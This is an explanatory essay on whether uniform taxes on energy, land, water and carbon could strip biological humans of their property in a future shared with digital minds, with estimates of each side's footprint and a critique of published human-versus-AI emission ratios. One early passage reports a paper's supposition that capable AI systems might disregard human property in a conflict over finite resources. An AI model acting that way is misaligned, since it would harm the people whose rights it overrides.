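# Taxes on the energy, land, water and carbon that human bodies need, in a world shared with digital minds

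## What is the argument that a resource tax could dispossess biological humans?

A resource tax is a charge on using something that comes from nature, such as energy, land, water or the atmosphere's capacity to hold carbon dioxide. Governments levy such taxes today to limit pollution and raise money, and many economists favour them. The worry concerns a possible future in which people share the world with a much larger population of minds that run on computers. A tax per kilowatt-hour or per square metre charges everyone the same rate, but a human body needs food, warmth, water and space, and a mind in a data centre may come to need far less of all of them. If so, a tax that doesn't single out humans could take most of what they own, and its supporters could still sincerely defend it as efficient or good for the environment.

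### The imagined setting

A biological human is a person living in a human body, who needs food, water, air, warmth and space. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It may be an AI system that a company trained or an emulation, which engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain into software. Most of the argument holds whether or not any digital mind is conscious.

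In the imagined setting, digital minds do nearly all the work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that once AI could perform every essential task without human help, the share of income going to human labour would fall towards zero. The share going to owners of physical capital, especially computers and robots, would rise towards the whole. People would then live on savings, shares, land and rents, and many have little of these. Growiec and colleagues cite figures for the United States that put the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, at 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that people who enter the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any paid work as well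 as a person) with small savings could not support themselves afterwards.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual" economy, in which AI systems control their own earnings and build up capital alongside human owners. Human property rights hold, and the human economy continues but makes up a shrinking share of the whole. They add that the two economies may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals because the planet is finite, and that sufficiently capable AI systems might then disregard human property altogether. The tax argument describes an outcome between these two, in which humans keep their title deeds, courts still enforce contracts, and dispossession happens through ordinary legislation.

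A resource tax weakens a common reassurance, that humans will be safe if the existing legal order survives. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on bringing AI systems into that order, argues that once AI outcompetes people economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on the survival of present laws, contracts and property rights. Taxation is part of the same legal order, so the order could survive intact and humans could still lose what it protects. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, an economist's detailed forecast of a world of emulations, expects humans to live comfortably on its margins, much as retirees do, but a resource tax could end that comfort.

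### Digital minds as users of resources

The largest difference between digital minds and humans is that digital minds can be copied. Anyone with spare hardware can duplicate software exactly and immediately, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital populations to grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in centuries. Each new copy competes for work with the earlier ones. If people or firms keep making digital minds as long as each new one earns at least what it costs to run, wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. Hanson estimates that most wages in a world of emulations would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

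Digital minds can also run at different speeds. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think that humanlike digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, above and below the human rate. If a tax made electricity too expensive for an emulation, it could therefore run at a thousandth of human speed for something like a thousandth of the price, whereas a human body can't reduce its needs this way.

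A digital mind does not eat, so it needs no farmland, and its housing and travel can be virtual. It still has a footprint (the energy, land, water or emissions attributable to one person or mind over a stated period) because computers need electricity, cooling, buildings and metals. In the emulation cities Hanson describes, cooling pipes alone fill about half the volume. A per-unit tax would therefore reach digital minds too, so the argument depends on how much smaller their footprint is than a human's.

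### How likely digital minds are

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put this question to 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers and policy specialists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and a few professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one eventually. The median probabilities by date were as follows.

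| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

These estimates may be too high because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, they recruited largely through networks of people who already take digital minds seriously. The split between groups fits that concern. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among researchers on digital minds and among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. For a tax argument, however, the figures may be too low, because the survey left out AI systems that feel nothing but could still do the work, use the power and perhaps hold property.

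Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the population would grow, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median respondent expected the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years and of a trillion within ten. The averages were about 89 and 498 years, because a few respondents expected far slower growth, and they exclude those who answered "never". The fast estimates are based on how much hardware may be available. If a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, and a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), then a trillion digital minds need 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP/s, and that much effective computing power may already exist when the first digital mind appears. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most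 likely to be capable of experience, but they expected trained AI systems to come first, so the early population would probably resemble descendants of today's AI models more than Hanson's emulations.

### Why governments tax by the unit

A per-unit tax is a fixed charge for each kilowatt-hour, tonne, litre or square metre, whoever uses it. Unlike an income tax, it does not fall when a person's income falls, so someone with no income who heats a flat still owes the charge on the heat.

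The familiar example is a carbon tax. A government charges fuel suppliers a set sum for every tonne of carbon dioxide their coal, oil or gas will release, and the suppliers pass much of it on in their prices. A tax of 50 dollars a tonne would add roughly 12 cents to the price of a litre of petrol, which releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide when burned.

One reason for such a tax is to correct an externality, which is a cost that one party's action imposes on others and that the party does not pay. A driver who burns petrol warms the climate for everybody and, without the tax, pays nothing for doing so. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the charge equal to the externality that one more unit causes, so that the driver has to weigh the whole cost of the trip. When newcomers bid up the price of land, tenants lose, but landlords gain what the tenants lose.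 Economists call this effect, which works only through prices, a pecuniary externality, and they do not ordinarily consider it a reason for a corrective tax.

The other reason to tax resources is revenue. A tax on wages discourages work and a tax on profits discourages investment or drives it abroad, but a tax on land can't shrink the supply of land or move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues report this case for taxing land in an AI economy, along with a similar one for taxing energy, which data centres need and which is already metered. They also repeat the point that a carbon tax can raise money and improve efficiency at once. But they doubt how much these taxes could raise, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that has historically been rather flat. It is also hard to separate the value of a plot from the value of what stands on it.

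Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a version of the idea in 2021, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. He suggested that the United States tax large firms and the unimproved value of land, and return the revenue in equal shares as a universal dividend. He took the land tax from Henry George, the nineteenth-century political economist. A government can achieve a similar result by capping total use or emissions and issuing permits to use or emit one unit each, which holders can sell.

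### The five premises

No published study appears to focus on a resource tax as a burden on human bodies. The idea has come up in informal online discussion, usually in a sentence or two. Growiec and colleagues come closest, discussing energy, land and carbon taxes and the dual economy in one paper, but they ask how the taxes would redistribute income among humans, and their formal model includes neither land nor energy. Shulman and Bostrom observe that democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control over transfer payments and the system of property rights, but they work through the case of a basic income, not a resource tax. These parts can be combined into an argument with five premises.

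1. A human needs far more matter and energy than a digital mind. The human side is easy to state. A body runs on about 120 watts of metabolic energy, the energy it takes from food, while people in the most developed nations use more than 10,000 watts each for all purposes, by the figures in *Humans* (2016), a study of population density and energy use. The digital side depends on machines that nobody has built. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a set of estimates of how much thinking a civilisation's energy could support, one digital brain-equivalent for every person on Earth would take about half of all primary energy (energy as it comes from nature, before losses in power stations and engines) if hardware stays on its current trajectory. On the optimistic trajectory less than 1% would do.

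2. Harm or scarcity justifies a uniform charge on each unit. Where use does damage, the charge equals the damage. Where the resource is merely scarce, the charge reflects what somebody else would have given for it, and in a crowded digital economy that could be a great deal, because the floor of an ordinary flat has room for rows of servers. In neither case does the payer's ability to pay enter into the rate.

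3. Each human therefore pays far more than each digital mind. If a human uses *h* units and a digital mind uses *d*, a charge of *t* per unit costs them *th* and *td*, and the ratio between the two bills is *h*/*d* however high or low the rate. Shulman and Bostrom imagine, purely as an illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. Each human would then pay 120 times as much energy tax as each digital mind. The words "each" and "per mind" carry a lot here. With a thousand digital minds to every human, those same invented numbers have the digital minds paying almost nine-tenths of the total, and a finance ministry could truthfully call them the main taxpayers.

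4. Humans without wages must sell assets to pay. Everyone has a subsistence need, the amount of a good below which a person cannot stay alive and healthy, and no tax rate can induce people to economise beyond it. Someone who lives on property can pay out of its yield for as long as the yield covers the tax and the other costs of living. After that some of the property has to go, next year's yield comes from a smaller holding, and the gap widens. How soon this happens, or whether it happens at all, depends on how fast the tax rises compared with the return on what people own.

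5. Because the tax is neutral in form and environmental in purpose, the loss looks legitimate. Expropriation means that public power takes property from its owner, either openly or through measures with the same effect. Anyone would recognise it in a law that confiscated human houses. A tax that sets one rate for all, names no group and answers a real environmental problem is much harder to recognise as expropriation, and those who vote for it need not wish humans any harm. The premise is about how courts, voters and the human taxpayers themselves would see the loss, and they could be mistaken.

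## How much does a human need, and how much would a digital mind need?

An adult who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of energy, an average of 120 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Smaller or less active people need less, but a body at complete rest still uses around 80 watts, which limits how much anyone can cut back. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) uses the 2.9 kilowatt-hour figure to add human metabolism to national energy statistics. It finds that this barely changes the totals for rich countries but clearly raises those for the poorest, where food makes up a substantial part of all the energy a person uses.

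### Feeding a body and keeping it comfortable

Producing food takes far more resources than the food itself contains. Farms occupy roughly 4.8 billion hectares worldwide, a third of it cropland and the rest pasture. That is about 6,000 square metres per person, a little less than a football pitch. The sunlight falling on each person's share averages more than a megawatt, and no energy statistic includes it. A person drinks two or three litres of water a day, but the world withdraws about 1,350 litres per person per day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, and farming takes around 70% of that.

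The food system also uses energy in tractors, fertiliser plants, lorries, refrigerators and kitchens. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that it used about 95 exajoules a year. That was around 430 watts for each of the seven billion people then alive, or three to four times the energy in the food. The food system now emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per person per year. Much of this is methane from cattle and rice fields and nitrous oxide from fertiliser, which switching to clean electricity would not remove.

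Most of the 6,000 square metres is due to what people choose to eat, above all meat and milk. An average hectare of cereals yields about four tonnes of grain a year, or some 13.6 million kilocalories. A person needs 0.9 million a year, so 670 square metres of ordinary grain land, or half as much very good wheat land, could supply one person's calories. People also need protein, fat and vitamins, and some food always spoils, so the actual minimum would be higher.

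The limit set by photosynthesis is much lower. Sunlight at ground level averages around 190 watts per square metre over the year, and plants can turn at most about 5% of it into plant matter. If all of that were edible, 13 square metres would supply 120 watts. No field comes close, but food could also be produced without fields, for instance by feeding bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity, which would need very little land. It would still need energy, because making food takes at least as much energy as the eater gets from it. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as edible energy, feeding one person would take 600 watts of electricity. Technology could therefore reduce the land a person needs by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it cannot reduce the energy below about 120 watts.

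The widest measure counts all the energy people use, including for heating, transport, industry and the food system. World primary energy use was about 620 exajoules in 2024, according to the figures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. That is 2.4 kilowatts per person, or twenty times the body's 120 watts. A person needs somewhere between these two amounts to stay alive and healthy, depending on climate, housing and how their food reaches them.

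### Why national inventories leave out breath

A person who burns 2,500 kilocalories a day breathes out about 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide daily, or 0.3 tonnes a year. All of humanity breathes out around 2.5 billion tonnes a year, about a fifteenth of what fossil fuels release. National greenhouse gas inventories nevertheless do not include human breath.

People's breathing adds no net carbon dioxide to the atmosphere from year to year, as long as crops regrow. A wheat plant builds its grain from carbon dioxide it took from the air a few months earlier. Somebody eats the bread and breathes the carbon out, and the next crop takes it up again. Burning coal, however, adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidelines countries follow when they compile emissions inventories, explicitly applies this reasoning to livestock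 and sets the net carbon dioxide from animals' breathing at zero.

The inventories do count the emissions from growing and delivering food, such as carbon dioxide from diesel, methane, nitrous oxide and carbon from cleared forests. A carbon tax based on them would raise the price of food but would not tax breath. The reasoning for leaving out breath would fail for food made from natural gas, because people who ate it would exhale fossil carbon.

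### The power that a brain's worth of computing takes

Dividing the number of operations a digital mind must perform each second (FLOP/s) by the number a computer can perform per joule of electricity (FLOP/J) gives an estimate of the power the mind would need, in joules per second, or watts.

Nobody can directly measure how much computing power would match a human brain, because brains do not perform arithmetic the way computers do. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He relied most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that artificial systems already imitate, such as the retina. He found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible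 and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s below 10%.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> for the brain's computation, with a central value of 10<sup>16</sup>. The spread comes mostly from what is counted. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives the low end. Adding the processing inside each neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical signalling around them, raises the total by orders of magnitude. A more recent brain model, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), gives 8.6×10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7×10<sup>18</sup>.

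For the second number, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J for machine-learning hardware in 2026, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Nvidia's B200 chip can in theory reach about 4×10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers and ten times that with 4-bit numbers, but real workloads lose much of this to moving data, cooling and waiting. The division gives the following.

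| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | Power at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J | Compared with a 120 W body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | Carlsmith's low end | 10 W | one-twelfth |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Low end of *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1 kW | 8 times |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | Its central value | 10 kW | about 80 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Its high end, and Carlsmith's | 100 kW | about 830 times |
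| 1.7×10<sup>18</sup> | High end of the 2025 brain model | 1.7 MW | about 14,000 times |

On the central figures, a digital mind would draw about 80 times as much power as a human body and about four times as much as an average person's whole primary energy use. Even that second comparison favours the machine, because its 10 kilowatts are electricity, and a power station that burns fuel needs about 25 kilowatts of primary energy to deliver them. Ten billion such minds would take five times the world's present energy supply. (The claim that one brain-equivalent per person would take half of it assumes hardware ten times as efficient as today's.)

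The first premise of the tax argument is that a human needs far more matter and energy than a digital mind. On present hardware, the premise is therefore false for energy. It could be true only if the estimates of the computation needed to match a brain are much too high. At Carlsmith's lowest estimate, a digital mind would run on 10 watts with today's hardware.

### How far efficiency could improve

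The argument depends on digital minds using much less power than human bodies. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy one human uses in a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 1 watt per mind if only the human's food energy is counted. A digital mind that ran on 2 watts would use a sixtieth of a body's power. To perform 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, it would need hardware that delivers 5×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J, 5,000 times the 2026 estimate. The hardware would also need to be ten times as efficient as the brain, which uses 20 watts for what is assumed to be the same amount of computation.

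Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued, the power a digital mind needs, on the central estimate, would fall to an average person's 2.4 kilowatts in five or six years, to a human body's 120 watts in about 17, and to 2 watts in 33. Progress on single chips shows signs of slowing. Nvidia's newest accelerator, the R200, performs fewer 4-bit operations per joule than the B200 before it, by the makers' peak figures in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. Its gains come from faster memory and better links between chips.

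Thermodynamics sets the ultimate limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9×10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so a joule is enough for at most 3.5×10<sup>20</sup> erasures. A mind running on 2 watts could make up to 7×10<sup>20</sup> erasures per second, or about 70,000 for each of its 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The leanest circuit that Ho and colleagues consider for multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors, so a 2-watt mind would be well within this limit.

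The chips that engineers know how to build would reach a limit much earlier. Ho and colleagues calculated that limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors, by adding up two uses of energy.

- Switching transistors. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, and a working chip needs control circuits around each multiplier, so they allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.
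- Charging the wires between transistors. This cost depends on the length of the wires and on the square of the voltage, and neither can shrink indefinitely. Wires already account for much of the energy a chip uses.

The paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J for 4-bit arithmetic, based on values drawn at random from the plausible range of each quantity. A mind performing 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second at that limit would use 2.1 watts. One standard deviation is a factor of about five either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 11 watts.

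Ho and colleagues expect chips to become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than the Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, on a like-for-like basis. Most of the rest of the 5,000-fold gain comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which they estimate cuts the energy per operation 16-fold. If a digital mind needed the same number of operations at 16 bits, it would draw 34 watts at the limit. Ho and colleagues note, however, that 4 bits agrees with existing estimates of the precision of the brain's own operations. Real machines also fall short of their chips' theoretical best, and one running at a tenth of the 4-bit limit's efficiency would draw 21 watts instead of 2.1.

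Other kinds of hardware might do better. Ho and colleagues leave out machines that combine memory and processing, as the brain does, and reversible computing, which doesn't erase bits. Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit altogether, but it would require a fundamental redesign of chips. The brain does this much work on 20 watts, so we know it is physically possible, and a machine that matched the brain would use a sixth of the power a body does. A ratio of six is much more plausible than a ratio of sixty, and it would support a much milder version of the tax argument.

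### Why operation counts do not settle the matter

A computer can perform as many operations per second as a brain without having a mind. Carlsmith's estimates assume suitable software, which may be very hard to create. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* treats brain-equivalents as a rough yardstick, not a count of minds.

The gap is widest for emulations, because an emulation has to copy a particular brain and can't take shortcuts that would do the same job. Nobody knows how much detail the copy must contain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists this as an open question even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. One of the most detailed simulations of the worm covers 136 neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawling towards food. None of the most detailed simulations includes neuropeptides, the signalling chemicals that reach neurons outside the ordinary synapses.

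Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain run from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. At present efficiency, the highest estimate would require 10<sup>18</sup> watts, about 50,000 times the world's energy use. Researchers have built a simulation at the scale of the human brain, though not an emulation of any person, using 14,000 graphics chips. If each chip drew 700 watts, as an H100 does at full load, the total would be nearly 10 megawatts.

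Operation counts also leave out memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step. Moving data can also take far more energy than computing with it. Ho and colleagues give about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for fetching one bit from a computer's main memory, against 0.15 for a 16-bit arithmetic operation. If each of 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second had to fetch one new 4-bit number, memory traffic alone would draw 200 kilowatts. Present AI systems avoid most of this by fetching a number once and using it many times, often for many users at once, but it is not obvious that a brain's synapses are suited to such reuse.

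An AI system that does not imitate a brain could need much less. Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's, so his figures show what might be enough, not what is necessary. The energy use of actual AI systems is better evidence for digital minds of this kind.

### What AI systems use now

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use to answer requests and adjusted them to count the same parts of the system. The middle value for a short chat answer was 0.34 watt-hours, about what a human body uses in ten seconds. An answer that used extended reasoning took 4.7 watt-hours, with a range from 1.1 to 34.

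Agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, use far more energy because they call the model again at each step and reread what they have done so far. Bahi estimates 150 watt-hours for one delegated task and 2,150 for a day in which a software developer uses coding agents. The daily figure is about three-quarters of the energy in a person's food for a day, but it doesn't show whether a machine uses less energy than a human worker for the same work. These are the weakest figures in the collection because they multiply the token counts in two people's usage logs by an estimated energy per token (a word or part of a word), and nobody metered the machines.

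*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports metered power for a coding agent that worked through 50 software repair tasks, one at a time, using a medium-sized model called Qwen3.8-27B. The whole system drew 1,406 watts on average, as much as twelve human bodies. The graphics chip drew around 800 watts while the model was generating text and 150 while the agent was waiting for other programs to run. Readings from the graphics chip alone would have missed about 44% of the energy.

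A different way of measuring gives a much lower figure. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reports estimates of energy use per token, based on metering the graphics chip during requests from a software agent. Each token the model wrote used about 0.97 joules, each new token it read used 0.03, and rereading a stored token took 0.0014. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. A model writing at that pace would use roughly 3 watts, not counting the energy used for reading. If such a small model counted as a digital mind, the first premise would already be close to true.

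The two results differ by a factor of more than 400 mainly because they count different shares of the machine's power toward one agent. The 1,406-watt figure includes everything one agent keeps switched on, even when idle. The 3-watt figure leaves out the rest of the computer and is based on the assumption that other work fills the idle time. Such choices are common throughout the field. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) adds the energy of failed attempts to that of the successful ones but leaves out loading the model, because a server loads it once for many tasks.

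Energy use also varies widely around the average. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of ways to set up agents for software work, found that more complex set-ups generally use more energy. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure per query by the number of visible prompts would miss 70% of the total now, and perhaps 93% in a scenario for 2030 with many more agents. Even so, they estimate that a university with 20,000 students now uses only about 17 megawatt-hours a year on AI, as much energy as 16 people get from food.

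The energy per request can also fall quickly without better chips. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in one year, according to Bahi. But demand for longer reasoning and more agents raises energy use, so past savings are a poor guide to how much a future AI system will use.

### Cooling, factories, water and land

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more energy. Data centres measure this as the ratio of the electricity entering the building to the electricity reaching the computers. Bahi uses 1.13 for large modern facilities, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives an industry average of about 1.3. Cooling therefore adds about 13 to 30% to a digital mind's energy use, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing it needs.

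Chip making is harder to assess. None of the per-task estimates that Bahi collected includes it, and hardware wears out or becomes obsolete within about five years, so a long-lived digital mind would repeatedly need new machines. Prices suggest that hardware will matter. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost 30,000 dollars in 2023 and that its electricity over five years would cost about 3,000. The chip's price covers profit, research and physical resources, so it does not show how much energy went into making the chip. Still, the comparison shows that electricity is a small part of the cost of running a digital mind today, whereas a tax on metals, factory water or factory power would affect that cost by raising the price of hardware.

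Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data centre that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate 1.5 litres on site for each kilowatt-hour. That gives an upper estimate of 360 litres a day for a 10-kilowatt mind, about a quarter of what the world now withdraws per person. Many data centres use less because they cool with outside air or closed loops. Power stations and chip factories also use water, which would add to the total.

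A data centre occupies little land compared with the land that supplies its power. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over a year. At that rate, a 10-kilowatt mind would need about 1,000 square metres of solar farm, and a 2-watt mind about 0.2 square metres. Nuclear or gas plants would need much less land.

| Per year-round average | A human today | A digital mind at 10 kW | A digital mind at 2 W |
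|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 120 W of food, 2,400 W of primary energy | 10,000 W of electricity | 2 W of electricity |
| Water | 1,350 litres a day withdrawn | up to 360 litres a day for cooling | up to 0.07 litres a day for cooling |
| Land | 6,000 m² of farmland | 1,000 m² of solar farm | 0.2 m² of solar farm |
| Greenhouse gases | about 6.5 tonnes a year | about 40 tonnes a year on today's average grid | about 8 kilograms a year on today's average grid |

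These figures are rough, and the columns do not cover exactly the same things, since the human one includes a whole way of life and the digital ones leave out hardware. They suggest that the premise may hold for some resources and not others. On present hardware, a digital mind would need more energy than a human and cause more emissions, but it would already need less land. Of the four, emissions are the easiest to change for a digital mind. A data centre that runs on solar or nuclear power emits very little, while cattle, rice fields and fertiliser produce emissions regardless of the source of electricity. A digital mind could therefore owe less than a human under a carbon tax long before it did under an energy tax.

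### What counts as one mind

All these comparisons assume that a digital mind runs at human speed. Hanson estimates that running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a 2-watt mind sped up a thousand times would draw about 2 kilowatts. In a calendar year it would use about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, 17 times as much as a body takes in as food and nearly as much as an average person's entire primary energy use. If it has experiences at all, it would live through a thousand years of them in that time, using 17.5 kilowatt-hours per year of experience, about a sixtieth of the energy a body takes in as food in a year.

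Resource use can be counted per calendar year or per year of experience, and each count suits a different question. The calendar year is the natural basis for comparing tax bills, because governments tax by the calendar year and charge two households with the same meter reading the same amount, however much the people in them experience. Years of experience are a better basis for comparing how efficiently resources support life and thought. If humans use more energy per year of experience, it doesn't necessarily follow that each human pays more tax. If most digital minds ran very fast, each could use less energy than a human per year of experience but more per calendar year, and so pay more tax.

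Copying and pausing also make the footprint per mind hard to define. A paused mind needs storage but almost no power, so a registry that counted a million paused copies as a million minds would bring the average digital footprint close to zero without saving any electricity. It is also unclear whether two running copies doing exactly the same thing at the same moment are two minds or one.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, had to decide what to count when he tried to forecast how many digital minds there will be. He defines them by observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. One could count individuals, the computation they perform, their welfare or their influence on society, but he points out that these measures can give different results. Individuals can't be matched to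 pieces of hardware, because one model on one cluster of chips might provide a hundred people with a hundred different virtual friends. He therefore counts roles, which makes those friends a hundred minds.

That choice greatly changes the energy figures. If the 1,406-watt machine from the coding experiment could serve a hundred such friends while drawing twice as much power, each would use about 28 watts, less than a quarter of what a body uses. If the whole machine counted as one mind, that mind would use more than twenty times as much power as a body. Shiller expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and he doubts that computing power will be the main constraint. A billion minds at 10 kilowatts each would use half as much energy as the world does now, so his forecast makes sense only if most of them need far less than the central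 brain estimate, share their hardware or spend most of the day switched off.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 6 watts for every person. Statistics include this in the 2.4 kilowatts of human energy use per person, since people own the machines and use the services. If AI systems came to own their earnings, the same electricity could be counted as theirs instead, even if the amount didn't change.

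A tax collector can mostly ignore how many digital minds there are, because a meter records kilowatt-hours. The number matters when someone compares what each human pays with what each digital mind pays. Anyone making that comparison has to say how fast the minds run, how many share a machine and whether paused ones count.

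## Have people already been measured or charged by the footprint of their bodies?

Researchers have measured people's footprints by comparing the emissions of a person and an AI system doing the same task. Charges are much rarer, and China came closest with a fee on parents who had more children than the law allowed. Officials justified the fee partly by the natural resources those children would use. Writers in medicine and philosophy have proposed charges on births and on body weight. New Zealand and Denmark drew up taxes on the gases that farm animals give off as they digest food.

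### A page written by a person and by a machine

The best-known comparison comes from Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*. They divided the average footprint of a US resident, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, by all the hours in a year to get 1.7 kilograms an hour. They assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, a figure from a magazine article that mentions Mark Twain's output. At that speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1,400 grams. For a resident of India, with a footprint of 1.9 tonnes a year, the same page accounts for 180 grams.

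They estimated that ChatGPT emits about 2.2 grams per query. Running the model made up 0.38 grams of this, according to an informal estimate they found online. The other 1.84 grams were each query's share of the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3, assuming that OpenAI retrained the whole model every month and answered 300 million queries a month.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less per page than an American writer, but dividing the writer's 1,400 grams by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams gives about 640. Its other ratios for writing have the same problem. For BLOOM, an open model that emits 1.6 grams per query, the paper gives a ratio of 1,400, but it should be about 875. The published ratios would roughly fit if each query produced 1.6 pages, but the one ChatGPT answer whose length the paper reports had 292 words, or 1.2 pages. The ratios for illustrations do follow from their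 inputs. The abstract gives 1,500 as the highest ratio for writing, but the highest in the calculations is 1,400, the figure UC Irvine (2023) had reported from the preprint.

Three of the four researchers returned to the question later that year. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared the environmental impact of a person writing a 500-word page with that of Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized open model, doing the same. They deliberately counted only part of the person's footprint, such as electricity and water used at home.

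| Per 500-word page | US resident | Llama-3-70B | US ratio | Ratio for a resident of India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.85 kWh | 0.020 kWh | 44 | 3.4 |
| Carbon dioxide | 800 g | 15 g | 53 | 13 |
| Water | 5.7 litres | 0.14 litres | 40 | 9.1 |
| Money | $12.10 | $0.08 | 150 | 16 |

They attributed the gap between their results and the earlier study's to different methods and more cautious choices, and did not revisit the earlier study's arithmetic. Counting all of an American's primary energy would have given an energy ratio of about 860, and counting all carbon dioxide would have given a carbon ratio of about 177. For a much smaller model, Gemma-2B-it, the ratios for the US resident were in the thousands.

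The human figure in the carbon row covers more than the one in the electricity row. The 0.85 kilowatt-hours are household electricity, which would emit about 330 grams at the US average of 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The 800 grams also include each person's share of the power that factories, shops and offices use. With household electricity alone, the carbon ratio would be about 22.

### How the choice of boundary changes the result

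These ratios depend far more on what researchers count for the human than on how efficient the computer is. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that a 75-watt laptop emits 27 grams in the time a person takes to write a page. Krohn (2023), in *AI emits far less carbon than humans doing the same task*, points out that this is only 12 times the figure for GPT-3.

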